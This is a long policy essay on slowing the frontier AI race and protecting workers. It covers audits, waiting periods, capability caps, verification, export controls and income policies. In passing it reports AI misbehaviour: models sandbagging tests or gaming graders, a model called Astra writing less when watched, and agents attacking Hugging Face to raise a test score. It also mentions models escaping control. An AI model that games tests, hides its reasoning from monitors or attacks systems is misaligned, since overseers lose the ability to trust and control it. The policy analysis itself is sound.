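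The federal review created under an executive order of 2 June raises another difficulty because its rules are confidential. In September, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) described a reported 30-day window in which companies hold models in secure environments and limit their own employees' access. If that is accurate, the review also works as a short waiting period, about twice as long as Anthropic's. But it seems to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Makers of open models also fear that customers will prefer closed rivals that appear to have government approval.

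A fair objection to most audit schemes is that they protect large companies, because much of the cost is fixed. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 10% at a start-up with $50 million. A law can exempt developers that use less than a set level of computing power, but it would then miss a small company that finds a way to build a dangerous model below that level.

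### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An evaluator embedded in a company can watch training, read internal reports and notice a broken promise early, whereas an auditor who arrives when a model is finished sees only what the company has prepared. Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden progress suggests that this could slow a race, because rivals can rely on one another's restraint only if they would soon find out about cheating. Before agreeing to hold back, a rival would want information such as METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

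Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator on a fifth of an employee's pay would eventually apply to work there. An evaluator who earned as much as the employees would depend on the same investors. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron. Another critic whom Karpf quotes argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

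Karpf was writing about a voluntary scheme, whereas Amodei's November plan would write the evaluators into law. That answers Karpf's point about revocation but not the one about money. Congress could charge all developers a levy, let a public body choose and pay the evaluators, and bar evaluators from working for a company they had recently inspected. Karpf also complains more broadly that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic, which already does what it wants others to do. That is a reason to examine the details, although a power to block unsafe models would also apply to Anthropic, and would first affect whichever developer had the strongest model.

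### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The waiting period is aimed at a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a waiting period for every new model, using the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. In that simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped for a delay of a year or two. If the delay keeps growing at the rate between these two results, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months, and a full year's delay would require a wait of roughly six months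 for every new model.

The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster. During a 60-day wait, the company does 60 days' work at the old pace instead of 66. If the new model would double the pace, the company does 60 days' work instead of 120. A wait is therefore a reasonable way to slow a sudden takeoff, when a new model is much better than the last, but a poor way to slow ordinary progress.

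Amodei's rule also has a loophole. It applies only to much more capable models, so a developer could release its improvements in many small steps, each too minor to count. Outsiders cannot see which model a company's engineers are using, so the rule depends on evaluators inside the company.

All the figures for delay come from a simulation. The closest real-world test is Anthropic's decision to postpone the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei reports that the company moved staff to security and found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. This suggests that a developer can use extra time well, though the count does not show how many of the issues were serious.

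### Capping capability, and how to measure it

A cap sets a level that no developer may pass until it meets some condition. The AI Futures Project defines pacing this way, as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer a softer version. Once automated AI research passed a dangerous threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm, and mainly want the government to prepare.

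Computing power is the easiest thing to cap because chips are physical objects, but a fixed cap becomes less effective as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could stay within the cap and build a system that would once have required eight times as much computing. The cap would have to keep falling, which gets harder to defend as it restricts more companies.

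OpenAI would rather cap capability itself, using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *n* words and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Stronger models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The measure is attractive for setting a threshold because it changes smoothly as models improve and needs no human judge.

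Comparing companies is much harder. Models read text in chunks, and developers divide it up differently. A model that read the same four words as two chunks, and gave the whole text the same probability, would score 16 instead of 4. Dividing by the number of letters instead of chunks solves this, but the companies would still have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who presented the idea, accepts that the figures are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

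In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that capping it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The third objection is the most serious. A company at the limit could keep advancing through reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Models trained this way can also learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the job. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement.

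Testing practical skills instead would cover more of what matters. But a company that wanted to stay below a limit would have reason to make its model do badly, and a model that detects a test might do badly without being told to. OpenAI proposes basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor a model. That may also be difficult to measure, since Astra tends to write down less when it detects that someone will read it.

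### The problem of antitrust

Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit their products. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to conspire in restraint of trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI developers can probably share safety research or agree on test methods with little legal risk. An agreement to limit how capable their models become, or how fast, is much closer to a classic cartel.

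Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's plan carries more legal risk because it relies on an agreement between companies. The simplest solution is for Congress to impose the limit, because companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt a specific safety agreement from antitrust law, with officials present to make sure that companies did not also coordinate on prices or wages. The Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, but either measure would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

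Unlike costly audits, which can protect the leading company, a cap would at least let its competitors catch up while it waited. For the same reason, opponents argue that a domestic cap would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that the cap would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. This is true only to the extent that Chinese companies depend on American work, and in Gan's model with a foreign rival, the leading country still lost its lead under a strict domestic rule.

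### Talking in a crisis

An incident channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a conflict, though it doesn't slow development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a high score on a test, and nobody had told them to attack. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might well mistake it for an attack by the US government. A call within the hour, with technical records that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

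The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even if the other side answers, it may not believe the caller, because a government that had ordered an attack would also describe it as an accident. For the AI channel to work, governments therefore need to agree on what counts as an incident and practise exchanging evidence before an emergency.

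*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that each country would adopt tests and safeguards for its own reasons, without making them conditional on what the other does. They could still compare methods. This approach doesn't require the countries to trust each other, and it suits precautions that a country would want even if its rival took none, such as stopping its own models from escaping. It doesn't work for precautions that are worth taking only if the rival takes them too, which is often true of a slowdown.

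### Checking an international limit

A limit that binds both countries would need verification. Large data centres are easy to find, since satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could also record where new chips go. The records would have gaps, because smugglers have already brought many advanced chips into China.

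Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. A data centre that answers customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one that generates practice answers for reinforcement learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model in training, and that the developer later show inspectors a training record that accounts for those copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. With enough overlap between these approaches, states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale development, but in 2025 many of the devices did not yet exist or had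 not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

Fist and colleagues still list verification technology among the things the US government should hurry to develop. No method yet seems able to detect a better algorithm that a few researchers keep secret, or a model that someone copied before the agreement began. Small groups of chips spread across many ordinary buildings would also be hard to find. An agreement could tolerate some of this if small-scale secret work were too slow to matter. Its safety therefore depends on how much computing power a dangerous advance requires, and that amount falls as methods improve.

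### Arms control or a cartel?

The missile treaty that Anthropic took as a model worked partly because missiles are easy to count. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 and let inspectors watch. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that whether this kind of agreement is possible depends on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement, so states refuse it.

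Limits on military AI are hard to verify. The same model can plan deliveries or an air campaign, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to know which it was used for might learn how to copy it. Monitoring devices that report only whether a rule has been kept would ease this problem, so research on them is very important.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel of the leading AI powers, which would control the supply of the technology to everyone else. Its members would need to know less about one another's programmes than under a treaty limiting those programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on it because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, even as they went on building their own against each other.

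China probably has little interest in such a cartel. Its companies publish open-weight models close to the American frontier, and joining would mean turning away some of the foreign users these models attract. China would also have to accept controls designed partly by the United States, which restricts its access to chips. It might change its mind if terrorists or criminals used an open model for a serious attack, because both governments would then have more to fear than to gain from the spread of AI. A cartel could reduce the number of competitors, but the United States and China would still be racing each other.

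## Which policies could share the gains and protect workers?

A slower race would give workers more time to adjust, but it would not replace lost wages. The policies that would help depend on how severe the losses are. If AI takes over some jobs while employers still need people for others, governments can help workers move into those jobs and support them in the meantime. If labour's share of income falls permanently, there may be too few decent jobs to move into, and people would need income that does not come from work. Nearly all the evidence on such policies comes from the milder case.

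### Retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme that began in 1974, paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) followed about 300,000 displaced workers. Officials assigned applications to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators were more likely to approve them than others. Similar workers therefore had different chances of getting help, which let Hyman separate the programme's effect from differences between applicants.

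Trainees gave up about $10,000 of income while they studied, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. By then the yearly gain had shrunk to nothing. Hyman thinks this is because short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. After counting the cost of courses, benefits and lost income, Hyman estimates a return of between 0% and 9.1% a year, and considers this a low estimate. An earlier evaluation, from 2012, found little benefit, although its trainees had to look for work during a severe recession.

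If skills learned during the years of import competition lost their value within a decade, skills learned now may lose it sooner. So far, though, the returns to retraining have risen. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people on federally funded courses with similar people who received only help with job searches. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of it came from moving into less exposed occupations. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't, so training itself may account for less of the gain. Workers can also keep moving into less exposed occupations only while those occupations have room.

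Many workers may not need much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations on how well their workers could cope with changing jobs. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 23.9 million score above the median. The other 11 million or so would be a more sensible target for public money.

### Wage insurance and longer benefits

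Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker accepts a lower-paid job. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers aged 50 or over could claim half the difference for up to two years, so someone who went from $40,000 to $30,000 would get $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studied 76,500 workers and compared those just above the age limit with those just below it. Disability insurance rules also change at 50, so the researchers subtracted the gap between the same age groups among workers who were denied TAA.

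Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned at least $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, while workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The scheme paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

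A national scheme might do less well. If most displaced workers had this insurance, some would get jobs that other people would otherwise have filled. Schemes in Canada and Germany had weaker results, partly because few people used them. Wage insurance also works only if there are lower-paid jobs to take.

Longer unemployment benefits would support people who have not found a new job. During the 2008 recession and the pandemic, extended benefits did little to discourage Americans from looking for work and helped them pay for essentials, according to research cited in Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026). But those slumps were temporary. If jobs lost to AI did not return, many of the same people would still be out of work when each extension ended.

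All of these policies are designed for people who have lost a job. But in the American payroll data, young people's employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous wage to insure and usually cannot claim unemployment benefits. These policies would therefore miss the group for which the evidence of harm is strongest.

### What $1,000 a month did

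Cash payments can reach people whether or not they have worked. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's Sam Altman founded, ran the largest recent American trial (The 19th, 2024). Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 a year on average before the trial.

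In the paper's January 2026 revision, people who received the larger sum earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut back on work by a similar amount. For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, so it was much better off overall.

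Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and no significant increase in degrees or new businesses. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but not after that. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that cash helps people find better work, or that it would lead most people to stop working.

The trial is much weaker evidence about a country where few people have jobs. According to Pathways to Work, a US government research database, 58% of the participants were employed. Pay for low-income workers was also rising rapidly during the trial, as Vivalt and colleagues note. The trial measured how many people choose to work less when work is available, a choice that hardly matters if there is no work. The thousand recipients, spread over two large regions, were also too few to change local wages,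 rents or prices, whereas payments to everyone might change them.

The money also came from outside, so nobody paid higher taxes to fund it. Giving $12,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, more than half of federal revenue. And participants knew the payments would end after three years, which was a good reason to keep a job.

### Alaska's dividend

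Alaska avoids some of these limits because it has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, from a fund built on oil income. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They argue that some people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends locally, which created jobs for others.

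Alaska's payments are small, however: residents get in a year roughly what the trial's participants got in a month. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division set the 2026 payment at $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs. The fund held $83 billion in 2025, according to Fortune, or about $110,000 per resident. To pay $12,000 a year from a 4% return, a fund would need $300,000 per person. Covering every American adult would take $81 trillion, which is probably more than the total value of all companies on American stock exchanges.

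Alaska's experience also shows the risk of relying on a dividend. APFC, the corporation that manages the fund, notes that a simple majority of the legislature can spend the fund's accumulated earnings. Legislators also decide how much of the money goes to residents, and the 2025 payment was one of the lowest in 20 years. Alaskans can vote out politicians who cut the dividend, but people who had lost their economic leverage might need stronger legal protection for their share.

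### Why revenue falls when need rises

Governments would have to pay for much of this from taxes on work, which now supply most of their revenue. The table illustrates the difficulty with an invented country that taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 10%. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Output | Wages | Income from capital | Tax revenue | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
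| **Before AI** | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 220 | 22% |
| **Labour share falls to 40%** | 1,200 | 480 | 720 | 216 | 18% |
| **Labour share falls to 20%** | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 | 210 | 14% |

In the last row, the economy has grown by half, but the government collects less than before. Workers have lost $300 billion in wages, and replacing them would take more than all of the government's revenue. The country can afford to do so because income from capital has tripled, but it taxes that income at only 10%. Doubling the rate to 20% would bring revenue back to 22% of output, if owners didn't respond by investing less or moving abroad.

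Higher taxes on wages would not solve the problem. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), show that the most a government can raise from them, as a share of output, is

*s* / (1 + *ε* × *s*),

where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and 5% when it is 5%.

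The American tax system may also encourage firms to replace people with machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after a tax reform in 2017. Suppose a worker would do a job for $70 after tax. If tax takes 30% of what the employer pays, the employer must pay $100. A machine that costs $90 before tax would cost about $95 with a 5% tax, so the employer buys the machine, although it uses $90 of resources to replace work that someone would have done for $70.

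Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best mix of taxes would have raised employment by about 4%. Korinek and Lockwood add that the tax on an investment can be negative when a company borrows to buy a machine and can both deduct the interest and rapidly write off the machine's cost.

### Taxing spending, capital or compute

Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless advise against relying on capital taxes at first. A tax on the ordinary return to investment discourages people from building the machines that would make the country richer. They prefer a consumption tax, because people who pay the same rate whether they spend now or later have no reason to save less. Owners of capital would pay the tax when they spent their profits. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace all current American taxes.

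*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that consumption taxes generally fall hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they have. Paying the revenue out equally can reverse this. Suppose nine people spend $20,000 each and a tenth person spends $320,000. A 25% tax raises $125,000, or $12,500 each if the government shares it equally. Each of the nine pays $5,000 in tax and ends up $7,500 ahead.

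A more serious weakness is that this tax does not reach profits that owners reinvest. A company that put everything into more data centres would pay little while its wealth and influence grew. Korinek and Lockwood accept that if AI systems absorbed a growing share of the economy's output in this way, governments would have to tax the systems' capital directly. Their simplest model gives a rate of about 4% a year, but another plausible choice of inputs gives 11%, so the right rate is less certain than the case for the tax.

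They judge taxes on AI itself by who the customer is. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription works like any sales tax, while a tax on a hospital's chips raises the cost of treating patients. Taxing machines that replace people could still steer companies towards tools that help people work better, but only while human labour remains valuable. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of these proposals, cites sceptics who doubt that governments could define or administer a robot tax.

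Korinek's advice happens to suit AI companies, which would prefer to avoid a tax on compute. The Brookings edition of *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid post on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no say in the analysis. The preference for taxing consumption is much older than AI, and many economists with no such connection share it.

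### Shares for everyone

Governments could instead give people, or a public fund, part of the capital. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance, because shares pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it transforms the economy. Suppose a government puts $1,000 into an account for a newborn. At a return of 7% a year, the account would be worth about $3,400 on the child's 18th birthday, and at 30% about $112,000.

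The United States has begun to open investment accounts for newborn children. These accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to open them to adults and allow them to include stakes in AI companies. But newborns would wait 18 years to use the money, which is a long time if AI can do most office work within a few years, and an adult who lost a job next year would have almost nothing saved in an account opened today.

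A government would also need a way to get the shares. Buying them takes tax money, and seizing them would frighten investors. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz for companies to pay a tax in shares instead of cash. If a company gave the government new shares equal to 1% of its existing stock every year, the government would own about 9.5% of the company after ten years. It would then profit from the companies it regulates, which could make it reluctant to slow them down.

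### A promise to share a windfall

AI companies could also bind themselves in advance to donate a large part of any extremely high profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea, which came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The commitment would apply only if a company's profits reached a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. At 1%, the threshold would be roughly $1.2 trillion a year, more than any company has ever earned.

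A company gives up little by signing while such profits are unlikely and no one knows who will win. But a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to avoid paying, for instance by moving profits to another firm or persuading a government to release it from the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law permits the promise, but a court might still be unable to enforce it decades later.

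No frontier developer appears to have adopted such a clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit instead received about a quarter of the company's shares, which may prove very valuable. OpenAI made this change long before returns reached the cap, which shows how easily a company can rewrite a promise of this kind.

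### Anthropic's plan

In its June framework, Anthropic ties policies to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| **About 5%** | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| **About 10%** | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used these up or cannot find a first job, rules to slow the pace of displacement |
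| **Above past peaks** | Lasting income support; possibly a basic income, public funds that own AI shares, and taxes on AI use, consumption or capital gains |

The payments for people who can't find a first job would fill the gap in existing programmes, but they begin only at the second level. Unemployment is a poor trigger for these payments, because young people's employment can fall without unemployment rising. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labour-market participation and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for these measures.

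Anthropic has an obvious interest in the design, because at the first two levels taxpayers would bear most of the cost and the tax credits would go to firms that adopt AI, which are Anthropic's customers. The framework says that Anthropic is willing to pay its "fair share", but it doesn't name an amount or endorse a particular tax. Amodei is a little more specific in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains could fund a basic income.

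*Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects. That is about 2% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Warnings of mass job losses also advertise how capable its products are, and its own economist saw no significant effect on American jobs in July, Fortune reported. But it would lose money or customers under some of its proposals. It supports rules on how fast AI can displace workers if unemployment reaches about 10%, provided they apply to every firm.

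### California's new laws

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes four laws on AI at work that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 30 September 2026. One stops employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Another requires employers to say, in the notices they already give before mass layoffs, whether AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. The other two restrict surveillance. Unions sponsored the first two laws, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of the cost of compliance and possible penalties.

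None of these laws pays displaced workers or prevents an employer from automating a job. In May, Newsom had ordered state agencies to study more ambitious ideas, including severance standards, employee ownership and "universal basic capital", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-Related Legislation Aims to Prepare California Businesses for Potential Disruption* (2026). The Decoder reported that the order also covered subsidies for companies that keep their workers.

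The layoff notices could give researchers better evidence of AI's effects than company announcements do, because the law would require employers to report the cause. But an employer could still blame a reorganisation for layoffs caused by AI, and one that stops hiring beginners without laying anyone off doesn't have to send a notice.

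## Do remedies for one of these risks worsen another?

If a government adopted many of these policies at once, some would work against others. Merging AI developers, for example, would leave fewer of them racing but concentrate control of the technology. A tax to support displaced workers could drive data centres to a rival country.

### One project instead of several

In Gan's model of racing companies, the risk of catastrophe is 81% with four or five companies, 75% with three and 53% with two. A single national project would have no domestic rivals but would still have foreign ones.

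*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers the case for combining Western efforts. One project would give spies fewer targets and could end racing between Western companies. Its effect on China is harder to predict. If the project widened the American lead, China might race less, or might speed up to avoid being left behind. Hadshar and Davidson find the overall balance very unclear, but tentatively guess that a merger would do harm by concentrating power, since it would remove the rival developers who could resist an AI-enabled coup.

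In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a project would defeat its own purpose. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would let its owner overpower even nuclear-armed states, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, a rival has good reason to attack before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman add that losing control of the system would be disastrous for its makers too, and that the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own country's democracy.

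The project would avoid provoking an attack only if rivals did not grasp its importance, did not know about it, or expected to win. If rivals did not grasp its importance, there would be no need to race them. The project would be very hard to hide because it would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. If rivals expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could no longer keep up by spying would have more reason to attack.

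The argument is strong against anyone who expects AGI to give one country a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that even AGI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, a national project is less alarming but also less necessary.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a coordination game, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. Their description implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their table swaps these two numbers. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two. The more a state gains by racing alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back.

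An international AI project could reassure rivals by including them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes giving such a project a monopoly on developing AGI, with rules to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. It draws on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. If China stayed out, it would face a stronger opponent, but if it joined, no serious competitor would be left to resist whoever gained control of the project.

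### Protecting a lead with export controls

A country without a secure lead can make the world less safe by slowing down. In Gan's model with a foreign rival, a ceiling on monthly risk cuts the danger from the leading country's own AI from 75% to 65%. A rule that makes researchers wait before using new models, much like Amodei's waiting period, cuts it to 68%. But if the rival keeps racing, the ceiling raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%, and the waiting rule raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous, and a less careful rival catches up.

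Export controls on chips are meant to prevent this by slowing the rival. The table gives Gan's estimates for a leader that pauses once while its rival races.

| Policy | Longest pause that keeps the lead | Worldwide risk after a 12-month pause | Worldwide risk after the longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| **Halve the growth of the rival's research capacity** | 13.4 months | 28% | 24% |
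| **Halve the rate at which the leader's advances reach the rival** | 15.2 months | 25% | 18% |

The first policy represents chip controls and the second better protection of research secrets. Most of the benefit of chip controls comes from the longer pause, so a leader that used the extra time to race would gain little safety from them.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. The Trump administration scrapped a broader rule in May 2025, and later that year it cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that these changes disrupt the plans of allies such as Japan and the Netherlands.

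In June 2026 the US government also required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government later lifted the restriction.

### Have the chip controls worked?

Chinese developers do have much less computing power. Feith, who supports the controls, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. By October 2026, no Chinese company had released a model trained with more than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

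Yet China's best models are still only months behind. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips, so the controls do not explain the whole gap. Nobody can observe how small the gap would be without the controls. Smuggling also weakens them. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally.

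The controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major US policy events, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and 0.012 for American ones. Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power. The Chinese government was already promoting open software, which may also have contributed. If the controls encouraged openness, they helped spread AI more widely but also made it harder to contain.

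Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) based its February argument for loosening the controls on the view that AI progress had reached a plateau, but progress has since sped up. Huang makes a stronger argument, that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips.

### Do controls provoke the other side?

The clearest response so far has been more trade restrictions. In October 2025 China limited exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. A Chinese official described the limits partly as a response to new American controls, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025).

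On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or ranks in the world's top ten. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. It would exempt technology that is already public, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to rush to release large models before the rules take effect.

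The commerce ministry said the draft was meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, so it is not simply retaliation. But the trade expert Wendy Cutler expects the United States to respond with its own restrictions, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026). KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the two governments were still making progress on their AI incident channel at the time. Trade restrictions have not ended cooperation, and no public evidence links them to sabotage.

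The greater danger may be a war over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. China would also have less to lose from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories if it could not buy the best chips they make.

Chip controls could make a pause easier or harder to agree on. In Gan's model, if the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch up after the leader stopped, and preventing it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Controls that kept the rival's computing power lower would therefore reduce the monitoring needed. But if they also raised the leader's expected share of power after a race from 50% to 55%, the rival would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19.

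A proposal before Congress to track the location of advanced chips could make smuggling them harder now and help inspectors check compliance with any future limit on AI development.

### Taxing AI alone

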